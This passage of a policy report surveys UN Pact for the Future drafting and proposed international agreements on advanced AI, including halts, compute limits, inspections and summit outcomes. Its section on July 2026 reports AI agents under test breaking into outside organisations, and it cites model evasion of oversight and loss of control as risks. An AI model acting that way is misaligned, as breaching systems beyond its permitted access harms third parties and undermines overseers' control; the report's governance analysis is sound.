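Germany and Namibia led the drafting of the Pact for the Future, which leaders were to adopt at the summit. They circulated the first draft on 26 January 2024, after receiving more than 80 written submissions, according to IISD's *Co-facilitators Present Zero Draft of Pact for the Future, Roadmap for Talks*. Over the next eight months, negotiators reduced the Secretary-General's task in the passage on global shocks and replaced its wording on sovereignty with wording on consent.

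| Text | The Secretary-General's task | Sovereignty and consent |
|---|---|---|
| Policy brief, March 2023 | Use a "standing authority" to convene a platform automatically | Full respect for states' sovereignty, territorial integrity and political independence |
| First draft, January 2024 | Write protocols and convene a platform when a shock occurs (the text "encourages" him to do so) | The same promise |
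| First revision, 14 May | Convene platforms, and develop protocols in consultation with members | Respect for the Charter; no separate mention of sovereignty |
| Second revision, 17 July | Develop protocols in consultation with members | "National ownership and consent" becomes a guiding principle; respect for international law as well as the Charter |
| Third revision, 27 August | Present protocols "for the consideration of Member States" | Unchanged |
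| Fourth revision, 13 September, and adopted text, 22 September | Consider approaches "within existing authorities" and in consultation with members | Unchanged |

In these drafts, "protocols" means internal UN procedures, not treaties. Even the strongest version would not have given any state new legal duties.

The second revision, the United Nations' *Pact for the Future Rev.2* (2024), went furthest to reassure states that feared intrusion. Its principle of consent gives an affected government a stronger basis for refusing than a promise to respect sovereignty, which leaves room for argument about which actions would violate it. The revision also protected the Security Council's role by name and dropped the direct request to convene platforms, leaving only the request for protocols.

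The August revision narrowed the plan again. It added that an armed conflict was not by itself a complex global shock. The Secretary-General would now "promote the coordination" of the multilateral system, whereas earlier drafts had him coordinate it. Hoffman took the request to present protocols as a sign that officials had already developed them. The request also gave governments a chance to reject them. He still predicted, before the next draft appeared, that governments would agree on some kind of coordinating mechanism.

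Seventeen days later, the fourth revision of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* (2024) dropped the platforms, the protocols and the criteria for starting and ending them. It also dropped the word "multistakeholder", which had pointed to a role for companies and campaign groups. According to Häring, the covering letter listed other changes but did not mention this one. The final text, in the United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations*, kept the new wording.

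The order of these changes suggests that fear of intrusion was not the only obstacle. Governments had secured the principle of consent by July, but the platform was still deleted in September. The phrase that replaced it, "within existing authorities", limits what the Secretary-General may do but does not give states more control over their territory, so it fits the objections about discretion and about bypassing existing bodies better than the objection about intrusion. This is an inference, because the drafts do not show which governments asked for the deletion. Some may also have doubted that the principle of consent would hold once a platform was running in a real emergency.

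Governments dropped the platform from the text but kept the principle of consent, which the platform had prompted them to discuss. In the adopted version, this broad principle limits international action, because "national ownership and consent" is to guide all future responses to complex global shocks.

Russia wanted more, and on the day of adoption it proposed an amendment restating the Charter's rule on domestic affairs. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for African states, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. Only Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Sudan and Syria voted with Russia. Many of the 143 probably accepted the principle but did not want to reopen a finished text. The Assembly then adopted the Pact without a vote.

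An annex to the same Pact did commit governments to a UN scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. These could advise and discuss, but they did not give the Secretary-General standing authority to decide that an emergency existed.

### What followed the summit

In the Pact, governments ask the Secretary-General only to consider how the UN might respond better to complex shocks. Some early accounts made this sound stronger than it was. Africanews (2024), for example, reported that the Pact included measures for "an immediate and coordinated response to complex shocks". In October 2024, the American delegate told the General Assembly that the Pact neither created nor changed any obligations under international law (United Nations, *18th plenary meeting*, 2024).

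In its speech at the same meeting, the European Union regretted the deletion of a different passage, on climate and security, but did not mention the platform. This suggests that the platform's supporters had not made it a priority. Supporters have less reason to fight for a modest proposal, even though it may be easier to accept.

UN officials have since completed two preparatory steps, according to the United Nations' *Action 54(a)*, a page tracking this part of the Pact. The Secretary-General's office set up an internal task team, with a deadline of April 2025. It then prepared a short paper, due that June, which mapped existing mechanisms, defined the main terms and explained how to involve governments. Officials planned to consult member states in the last quarter of 2025. The Secretary-General has no protocols to activate, because the Pact did not ask for any.

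The UN's shortage of money would make even the original plan harder to carry out. Guterres had intended to pay a platform's initial costs from existing resources and to borrow staff from the agencies. For 2026 the General Assembly approved a regular budget of about $3.45 billion, down from about $3.7 billion the year before, and cut more than 2,000 posts. Aid agencies have also lost much of their American funding. Even before these cuts, Hoffman had warned that UN-coordinated relief appeals routinely fell 35% to 45% short of the money requested. A platform could have helped set priorities for spending the remaining money, but agencies that were laying off staff would have struggled to lend it people.

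Guterres's second term ends on 31 December 2026, so any further proposal will be up to his successor. Candidates have reason to be careful about asking for wider powers, because any permanent member of the Security Council can veto their appointment. A new Secretary-General could still set up a temporary group once a crisis has begun and seek the Assembly's support afterwards, as Guterres did in 2022.

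## Staged plans for an international agreement on advanced AI

In 2024 governments declined to give the UN Secretary-General standing authority to call an emergency meeting. Researchers working on advanced AI have proposed agreements that would require much more of governments, including admitting foreign inspectors to data centres and limiting how companies train their models. Some want governments to halt work on the most capable systems, while others want a group of countries to build them together. The plans also differ over what would persuade governments to begin.

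### Six stages towards a halt

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose researchers regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival. The treaty would halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers could build it safely, which might take decades. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the halt.

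An appendix sets out six stages.

| Stage | What happens | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration, promise not to be first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets, and start tracking AI chips | Informal initiative |
| 2 | The two governments exchange confidential yearly reports on powerful systems and data centres, and give notice of large training runs | Informal initiative |
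| 3 | They lead talks on binding limits and test ways to check how chips are used | Start of the treaty phase |
| 4 | The formal agreement takes effect, with inspectors and a governing council | Treaty phase and institutional redesign together |
| 5 | Researchers use the halt to work on safety, and governments prepare for unemployment, misuse and concentrated power | Life under the new institution |
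| 6 | The world develops superintelligence safely | Life under the new institution |

Scher and colleagues call this path "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation". They divide it into stages because arms control has usually developed that way, and because governments could take the early steps before they are ready for the whole agreement. A single text would both bind the members and create the institution, as the UN Charter did.

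The stages have no dates and no test for moving from one to the next. Scher and colleagues expect governments to move through them as they become more alarmed. They judged that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. They believe leaders would act if they understood the danger, which would make disagreement about the risk the main obstacle.

Spending longer on declarations would also make the fourth stage harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed to train a model of a given ability to about a third each year. At that rate, it would fall about 81-fold in four years, so a model that needs a large data centre today might need only a small one. Tracking chips from the first stage would reduce this problem, because inspectors would at least know where to look.

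### Counting operations and chips

The number of arithmetic operations used to train a model roughly indicates how capable it may be. The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs free of controls. The upper limit is low; Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had already used about three times as many operations to train its V3 model. Companies could keep running their existing models but could not retrain them extensively.

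Inspectors would enforce the limits by monitoring the chips. Within 120 days, each member would have to place every large cluster in a declared site. A cluster counts as large if it is more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations but two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under that size could therefore train a small model in secret, but training a forbidden one would take impractically long.

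At the declared sites, members would accept inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use. Inspectors could also rerun samples of declared work to see whether the results matched. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find an undeclared site with 10,000 chips but might struggle to find one with fewer than 100. Chip production is easier to watch because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors.

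Limits on chips would soon become ineffective if training methods kept improving, so the draft also bans research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train. Officials would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that banning research is "normally a bad idea", but see no other way to keep the limits meaningful. The research ban would also be the hardest part to verify, because a few people with ordinary computers might discover a better method, while a large secret project needs many chips and staff.

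### A council with two members

An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement by consensus. It would appoint the head of the technical body that coordinates inspections, and could veto that body's decisions. It could also amend the agreement. Members outside the Council could suggest amendments but not vote on them.

The Council would be a supranational body for every state except the United States and China, which would keep their sovereignty in this respect because neither would face a new rule it had rejected. The UN Security Council gives five states a similar advantage. Scher and colleagues defend the small Council on the grounds that these two countries lead in AI, no agreement could work without them, and fewer governments can act faster, but they allow for more members.

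The consensus rule weakens inspections. A short-notice visit to a suspected secret site would need the Council's approval, so either government could block a visit to its own territory. Baruch had wanted to abolish this kind of veto in 1946. The draft partly compensates by letting both governments run their own verification and see everything the technical body learns. Runs in the monitored range would also need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. If one government refused a visit, the other would be warned but would have no agreed way to inspect the site.

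### Leaving the agreement, or never joining

Under MIRI's draft agreement, a member could withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty under an almost identical clause and kept its reactors. To prevent a repeat, the draft would require a state, before leaving, to remove its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment from its territory or make them permanently unusable, under supervision.

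Former members and states that never joined would still face the draft's "Protective Actions". A member with credible evidence that any state was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the work, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. Force would have to be proportionate and a last resort, with members trying sanctions and other pressure first except in an emergency. The attacker could not annex territory or change the government. The Council would review each attack afterwards, and other members would promise not to retaliate.

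Members would still be governed by consent, but only in a weak sense. Each would have accepted the exit terms when it joined, but might later be subject to amendments on which it had no vote. A state that never joined would not have consented at all, and the treaty could not bind it. Scher and colleagues appeal instead to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one. Lawyers already disagree about whether a state may strike first against an imminent attack, and here the danger would come from a system that did not yet exist.

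The Security Council could authorise force under Chapter VII, which all UN members have accepted. That would give the action a firmer legal basis, but Russia, Britain and France could veto it.

The argument for overriding a state's consent is that building superintelligence would expose everyone else to a possibly fatal risk without their consent. The argument is strong if the danger is as great as Scher and colleagues believe, but experts disagree about that. A government that thought the danger small would regard an attack on its data centres as aggression, so governments would have to agree about the risk before they could agree that the force was defensive.

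Force is also realistic only against weaker states. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. The United States and China could not bomb each other's data centres without risking nuclear war, so the threat would be weakest against the two countries with the most advanced developers. Acheson made the same objection to Baruch's penalties.

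### An agreed threshold instead of a crisis

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a different trigger, the start of an "intelligence explosion", in a note that Forethought published in January 2026 as work in progress. He expects AI to speed up technological development, including that of AI itself, until changes on the scale of the industrial revolution take months or years. Governments would define the starting point of this period in advance, and a panel of experts would decide when the world had reached it, guided by AI benchmarks, investment and economic data.

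The United States would promise beforehand to pause frontier AI development for one month once the panel had decided. During that month, it would host a convention, and other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too. Delegates would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space and the oceans, and the possible rights of digital beings. They would also consider how to protect democracy once machines could replace soldiers and police. MacAskill expects that the United States would still make the final decisions.

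The threshold would turn a gradual change into a single event that politicians and campaigners could prepare for. Ideally, it would come before AI became catastrophically dangerous and while other countries still had enough power to bargain with the United States. It should also come late enough for leaders to believe that the explosion was near and for AI systems to help with the drafting. But a panel's announcement would not show voters any harm, as a disaster would, and governments that distrusted the experts could dismiss it.

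One of the objections MacAskill himself raises is that the leading country has little reason to stop. He replies that a pause would make rivals less likely to steal its models, cut off its supplies or attack it, and that political leaders may fear losing their own positions in the upheaval. These reasons are more persuasive for a month's pause than for a long one, because the United States would give up little in a month.

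He has more trouble with the objection that the treaties would lose their force once the United States became overwhelmingly powerful. One of his answers, that the United States might keep its promises anyway, relies on goodwill. His other answer is that the convention could require later AI development to take place through an international collaboration, which could work if other countries gained real control over the collaboration before the balance of power changed.

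Another objection is that the convention suits only a moderately fast transition. Delegates would arrive too late if the change took days, and ordinary diplomacy could cope if it took decades. MacAskill expects something in between and suggests making the pause begin automatically. A commenter on the note warned that the explosion might never come, leaving governments waiting while smaller dangers accumulated. The panel might also declare the explosion too early because of one impressive benchmark result.

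MacAskill thinks the best alternative is to negotiate substantive rules now. He prefers to wait because governments would later understand the problem better and have AI to help them. He also hopes that a planned convention would encourage countries to settle some rules beforehand.

### One month at the speed of 2026

The San Francisco conference took two months even though it started from the great powers' draft, and the Montreal Protocol came two and a half years after its framework treaty. A one-month convention would have more subjects to cover than either. Its treaties would also need ratification before they bound anyone, so the pause could end before any new rules took effect.

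Rules written for the AI systems available in the month of the convention could be out of date by the time parliaments approved them. The American developer Anthropic estimated in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, task length would grow by about 19% in one month and about 180-fold in the two and a half years that the Montreal negotiators needed.

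Fast progress would also make it harder to tell when the threshold had been crossed. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. These figures are uncertain because the company used its own models to make the ratings. Even so, a panel that saw no sign of the threshold in February might have been arguing by August over whether the world had passed it.

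The United States could probably pause for a month and keep its lead, if that lead is as long as MacAskill assumes. Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would need about six months to catch up if the United States stopped alone, so a month would use up a sixth of the lead. It would be harder to have texts, delegations and methods of checking the pause ready before the month begins. MacAskill compares his plan to a constitutional convention, for which people often do most of the drafting beforehand. Because AI is advancing so fast, the convention could succeed only as the last step of negotiations that had started much earlier.

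### A joint project modelled on Intelsat

MacAskill's second plan is for several governments to build advanced AI together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies the Intelsat model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI able to do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Here MacAskill does allow for a sudden event, and he wants a detailed design ready in case one changes political opinion.

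The founders of MacAskill's project would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and also the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip industry. They would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and pay for much larger training runs than companies could otherwise afford. Members would need the project's permission for any training run of their own above 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times MIRI's limit. The project would eventually build superintelligence, which MIRI's plan aims to prevent.

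The United States would hold 52% of the shares and votes, the other founders 15% between them, and countries in good standing 10%. Later investors could buy the remaining 23%. The United States could decide ordinary questions alone. Major questions, such as when to release a model, would need two thirds of the vote and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

The two-thirds vote may restrain the United States less than it seems to. Companies could buy some of the remaining 23% of shares, but those shares would carry no votes. If companies bought all 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, just over two thirds. The only check on its power would then be the requirement for the founders' agreement, which the draft treaty at the end of the plan omits.

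The project would also have physical safeguards, meant to stop Washington from seizing it once AGI exists. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed it, the project would encrypt each finished model and divide it among the founding countries, so that nobody could use it unless two thirds of them agreed. These safeguards would fail if American officials could disable the switches or copy a model while it was running.

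The first terms would be temporary, as Intelsat's were. Members would make permanent arrangements within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But the United States' lead in AI might be growing by then, unlike its lead in satellites, and that would give the country less reason to compromise.

States outside the project could remain in good standing if they did not train very large models without permission or attack members. In return, they would receive a share of the profits, access to some of the project's models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. States that did not meet these conditions would lose all AI-related trade. This pressure resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade limits and leaves outsiders more choice than MIRI's threat of force does.

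MacAskill's plan invites China to join, but not as a founder, because he assumes that Washington would not accept it as one. Taiwan is not a founder either, which he hopes would make China more likely to join. China would still be buying a minority share in a project with an American majority. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites a lesson that Boudreaux and colleagues drew from the Baruch Plan, that rivals cannot be expected to see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. MacAskill's plan has this flaw, which he accepts in order to secure American support.

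### A treaty that would pause only some models

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a conditional treaty that would let development continue until testers found a model too dangerous. Developers would have to submit models above a computing threshold to audits during training. National AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would carry out the most sensitive tests, and accredited private firms would check each company's security and management. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, member states would have to ensure that development paused.

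Unlike some other proposals, this one does not exempt an international laboratory from the limits. It also lets the institutes set the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues found that other treaty plans suggested thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold range. They recommend revising the threshold regularly, because any fixed number would become too permissive as training methods improved.

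Governments would keep more control under the proposal by Scholefield and colleagues than under MIRI's draft. The proposal relies on a network of national institutes, and each state would be responsible for enforcing a pause on its own territory. Such an agreement could fit within the treaty phase without a new supranational body. But an institute might hesitate to stop a company that its government wanted to succeed. Foreign institutes might also be unable to check that institute's judgement, since a government may not let them examine its most sensitive models. The proposal calls for the institutes to recognise one another's results, which would require trust that rival governments often lack.

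The tests are another weakness. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's warning that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Researchers also disagree about whether testers should have to prove that a model is dangerous or developers should have to prove that it is safe. Under the first rule, a harmful model may pass, while developers may be unable to meet the second with present methods.

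Scholefield and colleagues suspect that the public may respond only to concrete harm, so they want companies to report incidents now. They also describe a proposal by the researcher Luca Righetti to design tests whose results would persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether AI could help non-experts create a biological weapon. A convincing result could prompt some of the action that a crisis would, without the casualties. It would have to convince governments that stood to lose from a pause, including the United States and China, which Scholefield and colleagues consider essential members of an agreement.

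### A compact for buyers as well as builders

Sundeep Waslekar, who earlier proposed the Global Governance Grid, has since turned to AI. His Strategic Foresight Group launched a report in Geneva on 6 July 2026 calling for a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks. According to Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026), it is concerned with cyber escalation, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and loss of human control. The compact would have five parts:

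- An international accord would define unacceptable uses, including AI that enables weapons of mass destruction.
- A protocol would set common standards for finding and managing extreme risks.
- Developers and governments would report accidents, near misses and newly discovered weaknesses through an international exchange.
- A multilateral insurance facility would require strict safety standards before it covered a high-risk system.
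- The most dangerous scientific models would need two approvals before release, one from the developer and one from an independent body.

These are parallel measures, and governments could begin with the least demanding. They would give up little sovereignty by reporting accidents. They would give up more by requiring the second approval, because an outside body could stop a release that a company and its government both wanted. How much more would depend largely on who appointed that body.

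The insurance facility's coverage would be hard to price because insurers rely on past losses, and there is no record of AI catastrophes. In the nuclear industry, governments have often limited the operator's liability or promised to cover part of the damage. A similar arrangement for AI would leave taxpayers with much of the risk, which could weaken the pressure that Waslekar hopes insurance would put on developers.

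His most useful idea is that countries that do not build advanced AI could still refuse to buy unsafe systems, or require systems to be certified before banks, hospitals and government offices use them. Founding Fuel names India and South Africa as countries whose markets and institutions give them influence. Such rules would let countries act without waiting for the United States or China to sign an agreement. These rules would do little about a system that escaped control inside a developer's laboratory before anyone bought it.

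Waslekar also observes that countries see the risk differently depending on how far their AI industries have developed. He therefore asks governments to agree on minimum safeguards and keep their other rules.

### Would an "IAEA for AI" work?

In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested an international body for superintelligence similar to the IAEA. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, reports that most analyses of the idea stress its limits. Critics argue that software is harder to monitor than uranium, that AI changes faster than institutions do, and that private companies dominate the field. They add that the IAEA has had trouble with enforcement and that AI has not caused a shared alarm like the one that followed Hiroshima.

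The objection about private companies is the weakest. International inspectors already visit privately owned chemical plants, because governments can compel companies on their territory to admit them. The contrast with Hiroshima is also weaker than it seems, since the Baruch Plan failed despite the alarm of 1945.

Software is a more serious problem. One reply, which the review credits to a 2023 study by Baker, is that inspectors could focus on chips, reducing the difficulty to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled. This works best for large training runs. But chips do not emit radiation that a detector could find, and anyone can copy a model once its developer has published it. Inspectors would also need to keep revising their limits because the computation needed for a dangerous model falls each year, whereas the IAEA's benchmark for a bomb's worth of plutonium can stay fixed.

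A deeper difference is which states would have to admit inspectors. The IAEA mainly checks countries without nuclear weapons, but an AI agency would have to start with the United States and China, where most of the leading developers work. The mutual inspections under New START are a closer model, which Scher and colleagues follow by giving American and Chinese inspectors parallel roles. But New START's inspections lapsed, so mutual checking can also break down.

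Many researchers in the review prefer to divide the work among several bodies. One might assess the science, another set standards and a third inspect chips. Governments could then start with the parts they already accept. But without a single body in charge, a danger could fall outside all their responsibilities, and states could join only the weaker bodies.

All of these designs still require the leading powers to want an agreement. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union were each vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. They consider a similar agreement on AI unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like and see a benefit in restraint.

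## What governments have agreed on AI, 2023 to 2026

Governments have agreed to much less on AI than any of these plans would require. They held four summits between November 2023 and February 2026, and each ended with a non-binding declaration. They also set up a scientific panel and a series of discussions at the UN. The first international treaty devoted to AI, which the Council of Europe adopted in 2024, leaves out national defence. In July 2026, AI systems being tested broke into the computers of outside organisations. That September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but the American government refused to slow development.

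### Four summits

| Summit | Main text | Who endorsed it | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, Britain, November 2023 | Declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI | 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China | No country that attended |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders' declaration and a longer ministerial statement | Ten countries and the EU signed the declaration; 27 and the EU signed the statement | China signed neither |
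| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | More than 50 countries, including China and India | The United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration on spreading the benefits of AI | Nearly 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States, Britain and China | No leading AI power |

At Bletchley, which the UK government (2023) presented as a world first, the United States and China endorsed the same account of the danger from AI. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Governments promised to study the risks together and develop their own policies, which they accepted might differ. The declaration did not require states to test models, limit them or tell each other about them.

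The next day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU met ten technology companies and agreed on the importance of working together to test new models, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China had joined the wider agreement on the danger but was not in this group. The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul six months later.

*The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024) describes the leaders' text as following on from Bletchley. Ministers were more specific in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* ("The World and Japan" Database, 2024), where they proposed to identify thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe unless its developer reduced them. Their examples of such risks included a model helping someone make a biological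 weapon and a model evading human oversight. Sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. This was the firmest promise of the summit, but no government could enforce it.

In Paris the hosts turned to access, jobs and energy use. The statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), lists bridging digital divides as a priority, and it applies only to civil uses of AI, according to a note in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025). According to Down To Earth's *AI Action Summit* (2025), the summit sidelined discussion of risks. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, while British officials thought the statement was too vague about global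 governance and did not deal properly with national security.

The United States did sign the New Delhi declaration, which was voluntary and mostly about sharing the benefits of AI. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

The AI summits gained signatures as they required less on safety, whereas reformers expect early declarations to lead to a treaty with the same commitments. The summits still had some lasting results. Around the time of the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States announced public institutes to test advanced models, and the summit commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety. Governments therefore have more people who could help draft and check an agreement than they had in 2023.

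### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In the Pact for the Future, governments promised a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. The General Assembly agreed on the terms of both in August 2025.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years as individuals. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer. Each year they must summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects without telling governments which policies to adopt. They cannot deal with military AI, and the resolution that created the panel does not oblige companies to give them information.

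The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a series of meetings where governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups discuss existing rules and others they might need. The UN General Assembly scheduled one for Geneva in July 2026 and another for New York in 2027. Under its resolution, the co-chairs summarise the discussion, and governments try to agree on shared priorities only later. The Geneva meeting was therefore not meant to produce commitments, and it placed no legal duties on governments.

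The United States opposed the UN's AI panel, although the panel can only publish reports. At a Security Council debate in September 2025, US representative Michael Kratsios rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach by the UN.

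That objection concerns sovereignty, but the panel does not reduce any state's legal freedom. The American government may have feared that expert findings would later become the basis for rules, as reformers hope. The panel can still work without American support, but it will know less about the most advanced systems if the companies that build them, most of which are American, do not cooperate.

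### A treaty that leaves out defence

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can also join. Countries that join must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess risks, give people a way to complain, and consider whether to ban some uses.

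Article 3 sets out what the convention does not cover:

- National defence is outside the convention entirely.
- A state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, though it must still respect international law.
- Research on systems that nobody yet uses is exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- Public authorities must follow the convention's rules. For private companies, each state can choose to apply the same rules or to take "other appropriate measures".

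The exemptions cover much of the activity that matters for catastrophic risk. A government could train a system for cyberattacks under the security exemption, and a company could develop a dangerous model for months under the research exemption. But the clause on testing might cover more than its drafters expected. If a model under test breaks into another organisation and exposes people's private data, lawyers could argue that the exemption no longer applies.

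Enforcement is also light. Members report to one another at a regular conference, and each appoints its own supervisors at home. The convention has no inspectors or court of its own.

The convention comes into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification would count towards the five but not the three. The United States signed under President Joe Biden, and Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU have also signed. A year after the convention opened for signature, nobody had ratified it, despite its wide exemptions.

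### The break-ins of July 2026

AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency.

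These incidents had some of the effects reformers expect from a crisis. They provided a concrete example for the argument about losing control of AI, and some of the strongest calls for restraint came from inside the industry.

| Date in 2026 | Response | What it created |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry and governments to control the pace of AI | A voluntary promise by his company; nothing for states |
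| 23 September | Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, briefed the UN Security Council | Contact |
| 25 September | The United States and China announced a dialogue and an incident channel | Contact, with a date for the next meeting |
| 29 September | Six American companies signed a White House accord | Voluntary promises by companies |
| 19 November | Presidents Trump and Xi reportedly agreed that people must take part in military decisions involving AI | A spoken political commitment |

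Employees of AI companies issued a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on pace, and worldwide cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the Indian news agency ANI. Unlike admitting evaluators, government cooperation is beyond a company's control because it requires the American and Chinese governments to negotiate.

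The Security Council heard the warning but had no duty to act on it, and the United States or China could veto any order.

President Trump made the White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, so it binds no other country. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The signatories include most of the leading American developers, so the accord could improve safety if they keep to it. A company that broke its promise would risk only its reputation and the president's displeasure.

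Trump did not accept the argument for slowing down. Three days before the signing he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported, and at the signing he promised never to "stifle" AI. The break-ins had persuaded him to accept internal controls and a line of communication with Beijing, but not a limit on what American companies build.

Chernobyl shows that governments can quickly turn a shock into a legal duty. The nuclear reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days. Five months later, states adopted a convention that obliges members to notify others at once of an accident whose radiation could harm them. It came into force that October. Chernobyl had spread radiation across Europe, so few governments could doubt that an accident abroad might hurt them. The break-ins of July 2026 did far less damage,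 and most of the response stayed within one country.

### A channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led it, according to a note by China's Ministry of Commerce (2026). The White House announced the results on 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit, and China confirmed them the next day.

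The American and Chinese announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely except for the name of the talks. The American text calls them a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", because the Trump administration uses that term for AI in general, while the Chinese text calls them an "AI Dialogue". Both governments would exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the next meeting was due by November, and *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, also gave that month. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the governments separately agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

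In November, Bessent said the United States and China would share methods of testing AI and be able to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said they would go on competing but had to reduce the risk of misunderstanding. For example, if an American AI agent attacked a Chinese network by accident, a quick explanation could stop Chinese officials from treating the attack as deliberate.

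The channel still lacked basic rules. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff it or what would follow an alert. The International Health Regulations, by contrast, set deadlines for assessing and reporting an outbreak. Without a similar deadline and a definition of what must be reported, neither government would clearly break a promise by staying silent. Each might also have reason to stay silent, because reporting an incident could reveal what its most advanced systems can do.

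The agreement to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow, reached in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, was more precise from the start. It specified the cables and equipment, and each government promised to keep its end working and deliver messages promptly to its leader. The agreement did not limit any weapon. A treaty banning most nuclear tests followed in August, but governments had been discussing a test ban since the 1950s, so the hotline did not cause it. Contact between governments can be useful in a crisis even if it never leads to a treaty.

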